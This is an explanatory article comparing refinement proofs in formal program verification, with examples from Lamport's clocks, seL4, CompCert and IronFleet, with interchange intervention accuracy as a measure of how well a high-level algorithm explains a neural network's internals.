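# Refinement proofs and interchange intervention accuracy: what a guarantee for every input says that a sampled average does not

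## What are a refinement proof and an interchange intervention accuracy?

A refinement proof is a mathematical argument that a detailed system, usually a computer program, never does anything that a simpler description of it forbids. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the percentage of interchange interventions, a kind of experiment on a neural network's internals, whose outcomes a simpler description of the network predicts correctly. Computer scientists developed the proof method in the 1970s and 1980s, largely for programs whose parts run at the same time. Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford introduced IIA in the early 2020s for interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Both are used to check whether reasoning about a small, readable description can safely replace reasoning about a large system that is hard to read.

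### Programs, specifications and refinement

A digital clock that shows hours and minutes is always in some *state*, an assignment of values to its variables, such as hour 9 and minute 59. One rule determines which state it may start in, and another determines which state may follow which. A clock described this way is a *state machine*. A *step* is a pair of successive states, and an *execution* is a whole sequence of states that follows both rules. Lamport (2026), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, treats every program as a state machine whose state is the values of the program's variables. A program can have many executions even on one input, because two concurrent processes may take their turns in different orders.

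A *specification*, a precise description of what a system is allowed to do, can also be a state machine, but a coarser one. Suppose the specification is the hour-and-minute clock and the actual device also shows seconds. If we hide the seconds, fifty-nine of every sixty steps change nothing visible, and the sixtieth advances the minute. Lamport's definition lets a specification stay in the same state for any number of steps, so each execution of the finer clock, with the seconds hidden, is an execution of the coarser one. This means that the finer clock *refines* the coarser one.

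The thumb is a very simple *refinement mapping*. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, define such a mapping as a function from the states of the detailed system to the states of the specification that carries steps to steps and allowed executions to allowed executions. It can do a good deal more than drop a variable. In another of Lamport's examples the specification adds two numbers in a single step, while the program adds them as children learn to at school, digit by digit from the right with a carry. The program stores each number as a list with the lowest digit first. Here is 23 plus 19:

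| Moment | Left of first number | Left of second number | Sum so far | Carry | What the mapping computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2 | 9, 1 | empty | 0 | 0 + 1 × (0 + 23 + 19) = 42 |
| After one digit | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 + 10 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 42 |
| After two digits | empty | empty | 2, 4 | 0 | 42 + 100 × (0 + 0 + 0) = 42 |

The last column adds the finished digits to everything still outstanding, shifted to its proper place. The total is 42 in every row. Under this mapping, which also has entries for the other variables, the program's first step corresponds to the one addition in the specification, and the later steps leave the specification's state unchanged.

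Three rows of a table prove nothing about 24 plus 19. A refinement proof has to deal with all pairs of numbers of all lengths, which it does by an induction over steps instead of a list of cases. Its conclusion has the form

$$\text{for every execution } \sigma \text{ of the program, } f(\sigma) \text{ is an execution of the specification,}$$

where $f$ applies the refinement mapping to each state of $\sigma$ in turn. In TLA+, the language Lamport designed for writing specifications, this becomes an ordinary logical implication between two formulas, as *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (2017) explains.

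Lamport admits that "every execution" is a lot to ask. He would be happy with a program that did the right thing 99.99 percent of the times he ran it, and he thinks extensive testing can achieve that for many programs. He worries about concurrent programs, whose operations can occur in so many orders that tests cover only a tiny fraction of them. A small change to the hardware or the operating system can cause failures in a concurrent program that has run correctly for years, so its success rate depends on the conditions in which it runs as well as on the program itself.

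### Networks, high-level models and swaps

A neural network turns an input into numbers and passes them through layers of arithmetic to produce an output. The numbers in between are its *activations*. Anyone who has the network can print all of them, but the printout means nothing to a human reader. Researchers therefore propose a *high-level model*, a small algorithm with named variables, as an explanation of what the network (the *low-level model*) is doing.

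*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and always gets the answer right. One candidate explanation is that it first computes an intermediate sum $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. A network that added $b$ and $c$ first, or computed no intermediate sum at all, would give the same answers, so checking answers cannot distinguish these explanations, however many inputs are tested.

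To separate them, one has to specify where in the network $S$ is represented. An *alignment* is a stated correspondence between the variables of the high-level model and parts of the network's activations. Here, it places $S$ at some location $L$ in the hidden layers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller definition, which also includes functions that translate activation values into values of the high-level variables, much as a refinement mapping does for program states. The location can be a subspace of an activation vector rather than a set of individual neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, uses a small subspace, which an optimiser searches for while the network stays fixed.

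The experiment is an *interchange intervention*, which uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Here the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6).

We can work out the high-level model's prediction by hand. On the base input, $S$ is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input, $S$ is 9. If we rerun the base input with $S$ set to 9, the third number is still 3, so the predicted output is 9 + 3 = 12.

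We then make the corresponding change in the network. We run it on (4, 5, 6) and copy the activations at $L$. Next, we run it on (1, 2, 3), replace the activations at $L$ with the copy, and run the remaining layers. If the network outputs 12, the explanation has passed this one test. An output of 6 would suggest that $L$ plays no part in the answer, and an output of 15 would suggest that $L$ already carries the whole total.

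An output of 12 doesn't show whether $L$ holds $a + b$ or $b + c$. If $L$ held $b + c$, the swap would put 5 + 6 = 11 there, the network would add the base's own 1, and the output would again be 12. This happens because every number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. A walk-through of the same example from the Stanford AI Lab uses a better pair, with base (1, 3, 5) and source (4, 5, 6). With that pair, the output would be 14 if $L$ held $a + b$ and 12 if it held $b + c$. The choice of pairs therefore affects what the test can detect, even in a toy problem where the network never gives a wrong answer.

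### From one swap to a score

IIA is what one gets by repeating the experiment and counting. Write $H_{S \leftarrow x'}(x)$ for the high-level model's output on base $x$ when $S$ takes the value it has on source $x'$, and $N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x)$ for the network's output after the matching swap, translated if necessary into the same terms. If $X$ is the set of inputs, the definition in Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, amounts to

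$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{x,\,x' \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\, H_{S \leftarrow x'}(x) = N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) \,\big].$$

The bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they differ, so the expression is the fraction of base-source pairs on which they agree. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a computer can try them all.

The same paper gives an example small enough to check by hand, a network that computes the logical "and" of two true-or-false inputs. The network adds two hidden numbers and outputs "true" if the sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four possible inputs. The proposed explanation is that the first hidden number stands for the first input and the second for the second. An interchange intervention with (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source replaces the base's first hidden number with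 the source's. The high-level model now has "true" in both places and predicts "true". In the network, the first hidden number is now 0.45 and the second is still 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the output is "false". No ordinary input produces that combination of hidden numbers, so ordinary testing could not have exposed the mismatch.

With four inputs, there are 16 ordered pairs for each hidden number, or 32 swaps in total. The network and the explanation disagree on six of them, so the IIA is 81.25 percent, even though ordinary accuracy is 100 percent. All six failures are among the eight swaps whose predicted output is "true", a pattern that can't be inferred from the IIA alone.

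Nobody can compute the full sum for a realistic network. A prompt of ten tokens (the word fragments that language models read) from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{47}$ inputs, and the number of pairs is the square of that. Researchers instead evaluate a random sample of pairs, as the 2022 paper acknowledges. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines IIA as an expected value over interventions drawn from a probability distribution that the researcher has to supply. The same network with the same explanation can therefore have several different IIAs, depending on the distribution.

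Later papers have used IIA in the same way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports it as a proportion of the pairs in a dataset. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) trains an alignment on one collection of swaps and then computes IIA on new ones. This is sensible, since a trained alignment could otherwise score well by fitting the swaps it was trained on. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) also uses pairs of base and source prompts, but it criticizes IIA on different grounds, arguing that the measure depends only on the high-level model's output and ignores the variables and mechanisms inside that model.

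### The two claims

Set next to each other, the refinement proof establishes

$$\forall \sigma \in \text{executions of the program}: \quad f(\sigma) \in \text{executions of the specification},$$

and an IIA of 99 percent on $n$ drawn pairs reports

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, H_{S \leftarrow x'_i}(x_i) = N_{L \leftarrow x'_i}(x_i) \,\big] = 0.99.$$

A refinement proof shows that every execution of a program does something the specification allows. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of sampled pairs on which the network does what the explanation predicts. A single bad execution would make the refinement claim false, while a single bad pair among a thousand lowers the accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

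The comparison is imperfect because a refinement proof covers runs the program can actually have, under whatever assumptions the proof makes about the program's surroundings, whereas an interchange intervention forces the network into states that may never arise by themselves. Still, the two traditions are closely related. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe that abstract interpretation, an established way to analyse programs by tracking coarse descriptions of their values, is a special case of the relation that IIA approximates. That relation has a version called exact abstraction, in which the network and the high-level model agree under every intervention in a stated set.

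Published scores are usually below 100 percent. The 2022 paper notes that a perfect IIA is rare in complex networks and suggests that the higher the score, the more "license" one has to reason about the high-level model in place of the network. This leaves open what the license covers. If the IIA over all million pairs of the adding problem were 99 percent, ten thousand swaps would fail. With that same score, the failures might be spread thinly, about ten for each base input, or they might nearly all belong to ten base inputs on which the explanation is almost always wrong. For a network too large to check exhaustively, the question is what a score of 95 or 99 percent on the sampled pairs justifies believing about an input that was not sampled.

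## How does a refinement proof cover every execution, and what does it assume?

A refinement proof can cover executions that nobody has run because it checks individual steps instead of whole executions. If a property holds in every starting state and every step preserves it, it holds throughout every execution, however long.

### From single steps to whole executions

Lamport (1996), in *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms*, works through a digital clock with tape over its minute display. Anyone looking at it sees an hour clock, whose specification has one variable, $hr$. The hour starts anywhere from 1 to 12, and each step either leaves it alone or changes it to

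$$hr' = (hr \bmod 12) + 1,$$

where the prime marks the value after the step. The formula adds one, except that 12 goes to 1. The clock under the tape has a second variable, $min$, which runs from 0 to 59. Each of its steps adds one to the minutes, with 59 going back to 0. If the minutes stood at 59, the same step also changes the hour by the formula above, and otherwise the hour stays as it was. The refinement mapping does the work of the tape: $f(hr, min) = hr$.

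The full clock can start at any of 720 times. Dropping the minutes always leaves an hour from 1 to 12, which is an allowed start for the hour clock. The full clock also has 720 possible steps, each of which moves it forward one minute. The 12 steps that begin at minute 59 change the hour in a way the hour clock allows. The other 708 leave the hour unchanged, which the hour clock also allows.

Let $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ be any execution of the full clock. The hour clock can start in $f(s_0)$. If it can follow the execution as far as $f(s_i)$, it can also follow it to $f(s_{i+1})$, because the step from $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$ maps either to an allowed step or to no change. By induction, it can follow the execution forever. The argument does not depend on the clock's starting time or on how long it has been running, so it holds for infinitely many executions.

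Lamport's first specification of the hour clock left out the "no change" option and required a new hour at every step. A more detailed clock that also shows minutes breaks that rule 59 times an hour, so the refinement fails even though the clock is correct. The attempt to relate this clock to the specification exposed the mistake in the specification.

Abadi and Lamport include the same two checks in their general definition of a refinement mapping, given in their 1988 report and its 1991 journal version. They also require the mapping to preserve everything an outside observer can see. These three conditions concern single states or pairs of states, never whole sequences.

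The step condition applies to steps from every state, including states the system never enters, which can make it too strict. Suppose a manufacturer builds the clock with a slightly different rule, which goes from 12 to 1 and otherwise adds 1. The two rules agree for hours 1 to 12, but the manufacturer's clock would go from 13 to 14, while the formula in the specification gives 2. The step check therefore fails at 13:59, even though the clock never shows that time.

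An invariant, a property that holds in every reachable state, lets us ignore such states. Here the invariant $I$ is that the hour lies between 1 and 12. It holds at the start, and every step preserves it, since 1 to 11 go to 2 to 12 and 12 goes to 1. With an invariant, the two things to prove are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{start:}\quad & s \text{ is initial} \;\Rightarrow\; I(s), \text{ and } f(s) \text{ is an allowed start};\\
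\text{step:}\quad & I(s) \text{ and } s \to t \;\Rightarrow\; I(t), \text{ and } f(s) \to f(t) \text{ is an allowed step or } f(s) = f(t).
\end{aligned}
$$

A person could check 720 clock steps one by one, but Euclid's algorithm has infinitely many possible inputs. Lamport uses this algorithm to introduce invariants in his recent book. It finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers $M$ and $N$. It starts with $x = M$ and $y = N$ and subtracts the smaller from the larger until the two are equal. From 12 and 16 it goes to 12 and 4, then 8 and 4, then 4 and 4, so the answer is 4. The invariant is that $x$ and $y$ always have the same greatest common divisor as $M$ and $N$. Each subtraction preserves this invariant because any number that divides both $x$ and $y$ also divides their difference, and any number that divides the difference and the smaller one also divides the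 larger. This argument applies to every pair of positive whole numbers.

Neither check rules out a clock that has stopped, because a step that changes nothing is always allowed. Lamport therefore also requires, in both specifications, that the clock keep advancing forever. This requirement needs a separate argument, which is short for the clock. If the minutes keep advancing, they pass from 59 to 0 at least once in every sixty advances, and the hour advances with them.

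### What passing tests leave open

Testing goes execution by execution. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra summed up its limits around 1970 in a remark that programmers still repeat: testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, give an example one line long, in the programming language C:

`if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`

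The tests $x = 4, y = 2$ and $x = 8, y = 16$ together run every line and take both branches without an error. But the program divides by zero when $x = 0$ and $y = -1$, and when $x = -1$ and $y = 0$. The division can also overflow, which Klein and colleagues don't mention. If $x$ is the most negative integer the machine can store and $y$ is $-1$, the quotient is one more than the largest integer it can store.

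Klein and colleagues concede that any human tester would think of trying zero, but in a bigger program nobody can be sure of having thought of everything. Random testing would do badly even on this one line. With 32-bit integers, about $2^{32}$ of the $2^{64}$ possible pairs cause a division by zero, or one in 4.3 billion. A million pairs drawn uniformly at random would miss all of them 99.98 percent of the time. Someone trying to prove the line safe would find the problem at once, because they would have to show that $y$ is nonzero whenever $x < y$, which is false.

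### A proof about a whole kernel

Klein and colleagues use the one-line program to introduce a much larger proof about their seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is a pared-down kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do arbitrary damage. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor).

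The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel as a state machine. The abstract specification describes what every operation does but leaves some choices open. For example, it allows any ready task to run next. The executable specification selects the task by priority and then by turns. The C code implements the same rule with pointers and linked lists. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract one. They used a relation between states instead of a function, but as with the clock, each step of the more detailed machine needs a matching step of the coarser one. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked the whole proof.

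Designing, specifying and programming the kernel took about 30 person-months. The proof took about 20 person-years, including about nine spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and its script is 200,000 lines long. In the refinement between the two specifications, proving invariants took 80 percent of the effort and matching steps took the other 20 percent. The team proved about 80 invariants of the executable specification, such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. For each invariant, they had to show that every kernel operation preserves it, including operations that seem unrelated to it.

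Comparing the C code with the executable specification uncovered 160 bugs, only 16 of which were also found by testing, early use and automatic code analysis. Many of the 160 could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. However, a later change to the code can invalidate the proof. One change that affected less than 5 percent of the code broke important invariants and required about a person-year of further proof work.

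Klein and colleagues modelled a user's program as something that can change any memory open to it, in any way, at any time. The proof therefore covers malicious programs as well as buggy and well-behaved ones, without an estimate of how common each kind is. If a program passes the kernel nonsensical or carefully crafted arguments, the kernel returns the specified error message and keeps running. An IIA can't offer this assurance by itself because it is an average.

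### What "every" leaves out

Klein and colleagues describe their result as taking 7,500 lines of C out of the equation. That is fewer than 8,700 because about 1,200 lines start the kernel up, and the theorem concerns a kernel that is already running. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, a page on the project's website, sets out what one still has to take on trust, including the following:

- The assembly code is correct. On ARM processors this now comes to about 340 lines, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling the hardware directly.
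- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts. If someone has tampered with it, or a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the theorem no longer applies.
- The start-up code leaves the kernel in a proper initial state. This is the base case of the induction, and without it the proof about steps establishes nothing.
- No device with direct memory access misbehaves. Such devices read and write memory without going through the processor, so a faulty one could overwrite the kernel itself.
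- For the separate proof that programs cannot learn each other's secrets, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. The project knows that this is false. A program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes, and the proof does not cover such timing channels.

Some of the original assumptions are no longer needed. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions, was correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output for seL4 instead. Other restrictions remain, and versions of seL4 that use several processor cores at once are still unverified.

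The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. Small defects have since turned up in every category the proof does not cover, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The developers still run hundreds of tests on every code change. Some cover the unverified parts, and others check whether the specification describes what the developers wanted.

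### Where the bugs were in verified software

Outsiders have also looked for bugs in other verified systems, so the evidence isn't limited to what projects report about themselves. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs across three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several machines and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in a specified sense.

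| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer connecting the verified program to the operating system and network | 11 | Verdi's server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when one did not |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the proof-finding program crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report that the code had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not forbid carrying out the same request twice |
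| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

One of the eleven bugs in the connecting layer is harder to classify than the table suggests, because it crashed Verdi inside a function that the proof tool had generated from verified code. The function calls itself once for each missing log entry, and when one machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, those calls used up the memory set aside for them. The proof treated the function as a mathematical object with no memory limit.

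Fonseca and colleagues showed the gap in the IronFleet specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer recognised duplicate requests. The changed program still passed verification. The developers replied that they already knew the specification didn't cover duplicate requests, and that the consistency property they had set out to prove, as they understood it, didn't cover them either. Many users would expect each request to take effect exactly once. A proof checker can't settle this disagreement, because it only checks the program against the specification.

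Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the machines agree with one another, but found none. One year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included twelve protocol errors, at least one in each. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are far larger and do much more. The location of the bugs is better evidence. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three, had no bugs in its connecting layer.

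Compilers show the same pattern. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier project that tested eleven compilers, mostly with randomly generated programs, and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of these were in CompCert. Six of the eleven caused silently wrong output and were in the unverified front end, which processes the source text before the verified part runs. A couple more came from a description of the PowerPC processor that omitted a limit on the size of a number. The testers ran tests on CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no faults in its optimising middle part, although they had found such faults in every other compiler.

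Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, traced several later bugs, again mostly to the boundaries of the proof. The proof ends at a data structure that represents the instructions, and unverified code prints them as text. In one variant of CompCert, that code printed the instruction "nand" as "and", its opposite. For four processor families, the unverified code for copying blocks of memory contained a wrong test, so the compiler could produce incorrect programs without warning.

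Monniaux and Boulmé also found errors in the formal description of the processors, which is part of the theorem's statement. For several operations, the description omitted registers (small storage slots in the processor) that the operation overwrites. As far as they could tell, this never led to wrong output, because CompCert happened not to keep anything important in those registers. If a developer had added a common optimisation for the affected processors, the compiler would have produced incorrect programs "though all proofs would go through".

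A theorem can also cover less than its users suppose. CompCert's proof originally applied only to programs compiled as a single unit, but most large C programs consist of many separate files. Researchers who extended the proof to separate files found a two-file program that printed 2 instead of 0. The bug was in an analysis inside the verified part of the compiler, but the original theorem was still true because it did not apply to programs compiled from separate files.

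The proof checker can contain errors too. Monniaux and Boulmé repeat an estimate of one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof checker used for CompCert, but they think it very unlikely that anyone would exploit such a bug by accident. The tool failures that Fonseca and colleagues found were outside the parts that do the logical reasoning.

These records suggest that anyone deciding how far to trust a verified system should look first at its specification and the places where it meets unverified code. They don't suggest that sampling could replace the proof. The compiler researcher John Regehr once ran a million random programs through CompCert and two unverified compilers, GCC and Clang, with the unverified compilers' optimisers switched off. He detected no incorrect translations by any of the three, though one program in an earlier million had exposed a GCC bug. The later result supports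 a low failure rate for all three compilers on programs of that kind, but only CompCert also had a proof about programs outside the sample.

### From executions to inputs and interventions

A neural network's executions are much simpler than a kernel's. In a *feed-forward* network, activations pass from layer to layer without looping back, so each input produces one short run with a fixed number of steps. The run is deterministic, apart from small rounding differences between machines, and no other process can interleave its steps with the network's. Covering every execution therefore means covering every input, and the difficulty is the number of inputs rather than the length or order of the steps.

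The proof about the clock could ignore hour 13 because the clock never reaches it. Interchange interventions can force a network into states it never reaches in ordinary runs, so an invariant that holds only in those runs doesn't cover them. A claim about the network as strong as the one proved for seL4 would have to hold for every base input, every source input and every choice of variables to swap.

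## When would an interchange intervention accuracy amount to a claim about every input?

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) covers every input in a stated finite set when it is 100 percent and is calculated over every pair of inputs in that set. The network and the high-level model then agree on every swap of the tested variable, which is what exact abstraction on that set means. A score of 100 percent on a random sample of pairs shows only that the two agree on the sampled pairs. Geiger and colleagues (2022) make this distinction.

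### All 32 swaps of a small network

The network for the logical "and", with its IIA of 81.25 percent, is small enough to check completely. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and call the inputs $a$ and $b$. The two hidden numbers are

$$h_1 = 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad h_2 = 0.05a + 0.5b,$$

and the network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
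| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

Swapping $h_1$ adds the source's $h_1$ to the base's $h_2$. The high-level model predicts "true" if the source's first input and the base's second input are both true. Two sources and two bases qualify, and their four combinations give sums of 1.05, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.95. Only 1.05 exceeds 1, so three of the four swaps fail. Swapping $h_2$ produces the same four sums and three more failures. In the other 24 swaps, the prediction is "false" and the sum is at most 0.60, so they all pass, which brings the total to 26 passes out of 32.

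Four of the six failures are exact ties at 1.00. If the network's rule counted a tie as "true", the network would still be right on all four ordinary inputs, but its IIA would rise to 93.75 percent. The score also depends on which swaps are included. Eight of the 32 pair an input with itself, which changes nothing, so the network passes them because its ordinary answers are right. Without those eight, the score under the original rule is 75 percent.

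Someone who tried only five swaps, drawn at random with replacement, would have a 35 percent chance of seeing no failure and reporting an IIA of 100 percent.

Geiger and colleagues then repaired the network with a single step of *interchange intervention training*, which adjusts the weights so that swapped runs give the output the high-level model predicts. Afterwards, all 32 swaps pass, and none is close to a tie. This 100 percent accuracy is a claim about every input, but there are only four inputs.

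The same approach works for somewhat larger networks. In the 2025 version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues hand-built a network that decides whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 inputs. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each pair. There are 6,561 possible swaps for each variable alone and 531,441 that replace both from separate sources. A program confirmed that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. The network was designed to pass this check, and even with 81 inputs, a complete check took more than half a million cases.

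### Averages and worst cases

Since few trained networks agree perfectly with their explanations, researchers need a measure of partial agreement. Geiger and colleagues offer a general one, which they call *approximate transformation*. It leaves three choices to the researcher:

- a similarity function, which compares the network's state after an intervention, translated into high-level terms, with the state of the high-level model after the matching intervention;
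- a probability distribution over interventions, which determines how much each one counts;
- a statistic, such as the mean, which turns all the comparisons into one number.

In symbols, the measure is

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(N_i),\; H_{\omega(i)}\big)\Big],$$

where $N_i$ is the state of the network after intervention $i$, $\tau$ translates states, $\omega$ translates interventions, $P$ is the distribution and $\mathbb{S}$ is the statistic. IIA is the special case in which the similarity is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they don't, and the statistic is the mean.

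One of their examples compares ordinary addition with a high-level model that can add only multiples of ten. Each number is first rounded down, so 27 plus 64 becomes 20 plus 60. The model answers 80, while the true sum, 91, rounds down to 90. The model is off by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and it is exact otherwise. The mean error is therefore 4.5, and the largest error is 10.

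The basic measure in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) is the maximum distance between the two models' results over all allowed interventions and all background conditions. The paper shows that this distance is zero if and only if the abstraction is exact. The mean and the maximum therefore agree when there is no error. If every pair in a finite set has nonzero weight, an IIA of 100 percent implies a largest error of zero, and the reverse holds if the distance concerns only the output.

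When IIA is below 100 percent, it can rank networks in the opposite order from their largest error. The task of adding three digits, for example, has a million pairs of inputs. If one network gives the predicted answer on every swap except one, where it is off by 20, its IIA is 99.9999 percent. If another network's answer is one too high on every swap, its IIA is zero, but its largest error is 1. Someone who needs exact answers nearly all the time would prefer the first network, and someone who needs a guarantee that no answer is badly wrong would prefer the second.

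Beckers and colleagues also define measures between these extremes. One averages over background conditions but still takes the worst intervention in the detailed system. Another uses an *intervention distribution*, which specifies how likely each detailed way of carrying out a high-level change is. It averages over those ways and then takes the worst high-level change. Applied to the swaps of the original "and" network, with a distance of 1 for any wrong output and equal weight on each base and source, the measures come out as follows:

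| What the measure averages over | What it takes the worst of | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 swaps (as IIA does) | Nothing | 18.75% |
| Bases, and sources that give the variable the same value | The value set in the high-level model | 37.5% |
| Bases | The hidden number copied into the network | 50% |
| Nothing | Individual swaps | 100% |

The 37.5 percent comes from setting the first variable to "true", which fails in three of eight swaps. The 50 percent comes from copying in the hidden number 0.45, which fails for two of the four bases.

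Averaging can be defended when the distribution of inputs resembles what will actually happen. Beckers and colleagues point out that the purpose of an abstraction is often to leave out rare boundary cases. The ideal gas law, for example, applies to gases in equilibrium. When people set a room to 70°F, they don't consider the possibility of superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average comes out right. A heater with a fan makes that extremely unlikely, but we have to know how the heater works to judge this. We have no such distribution for the behaviour of a user's program running on seL4, which is why Klein and colleagues allowed it to do anything at all.

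### What is claimed, and how it was established

Whether a claim concerns an average or every case is a separate matter from whether someone established it by sampling or by proof. All four combinations occur:

| | Established by sampling | Established by proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Average claim** | An IIA of 99 percent on 1,000 random pairs, which estimates the mean with some margin of error | An IIA of exactly 81.25 percent for the "and" network, from a count of all 32 swaps |
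| **Universal claim** | No failure in 1,000 random pairs, which leaves all other pairs open | Agreement on all 32 swaps after retraining; the refinement proof for the clock |

A complete count belongs in the right-hand column because it leaves no case out. But proving an average does not guarantee that every swap succeeds. The 81.25 percent is certain, and six swaps still fail. Sampling can refute a universal claim but never establish one, as Dijkstra said of testing. A reported IIA of 100 percent on sampled pairs is therefore an estimate of an average, even though it looks like a proved universal claim.

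### The choice of alignment

So far the alignment has been fixed, with the first hidden number standing for the first input and the second for the second. Researchers usually search for an alignment that gives a high score. In the "and" network, each hidden number contains a small contribution from the other input, but an invertible linear map can undo this mixing and recover $a$ and $b$. If we apply the map, swap $a$ instead of $h_1$, and then reverse the map, the swap with base (false, true) and source (true, false) puts the network in exactly the state it has on (true, true), so it outputs "true", as predicted. All 32 swaps now pass, and the IIA rises from 81.25 to 100 percent without any change to the network.

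The hidden layer contains both inputs in a slightly mixed form, so this alignment isn't wrong. But every swap now produces a state that some ordinary input also produces, so the perfect score follows from the four right answers on ordinary inputs and gives no further information about how the network works.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a far more general result. If the alignment may use any invertible map, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is an exact abstraction of any network under interchange interventions, provided that five assumptions hold:

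- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. Sutter and colleagues showed that randomly initialised transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely satisfy this if one ignores rounding.
- In every layer, each possible output results from at least one setting of the activations. This can fail in theory, but it seems to hold for language models in practice.
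- The network's layers have enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions suggest how such a map can work. Because each input produces different activations, the map can assign to them whatever value the algorithm's variable should have, even if the network doesn't use that value. A swap then creates a combination of values that no ordinary input produces. The reverse map can send this combination to any activations that yield the predicted output, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map therefore acts as a lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as extreme overfitting.

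A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so they also trained maps of increasing complexity. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal. With the most complex map, a small network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80 percent. In another task, the network is given a sentence in which one person gives or says something to another, and has to name the recipient. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the right answer is "Juana". Language models with random weights can't do this, yet with a complex map they reached an IIA of 100 percent. These networks violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover these experiments. Since the networks had learned nothing, much of the IIA must have come from the maps.

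The researchers computed these scores on swaps they had kept out of the maps' training, but this usual precaution against overfitting did not help. A stricter test, in which the test sentences contained only names absent from the training sentences, gave a low IIA. Complex maps also didn't always succeed. For an algorithm that copies the first vector and works from the copy, the score stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they used.

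### Why covering every input doesn't solve this

The theorem already covers every pair of inputs. What it proves has the form

$$\exists \text{ alignment} \;\; \forall \text{ base, source}: \text{ network and algorithm agree},$$

and it proves this for every algorithm that solves the task, including algorithms that contradict one another about what happens inside the network. Testing more pairs, or all of them, only requires a longer lookup table.

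The same problem arises without a lookup table. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example that amounts to two circuits. Each receives two pairs of bits and outputs 1 if both pairs match or neither does. The first circuit computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The second computes whether the first pair matches, computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and copies that answer to the output. It never stores whether the second pair matches. But its two stored bits are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so one can define a new variable for whether the stored bits are equal and use it to describe the circuit. Under that description, the second circuit agrees with the first under every intervention. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that exactness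 shows that two models agree under matching interventions, but not where the detailed model represents each high-level variable.

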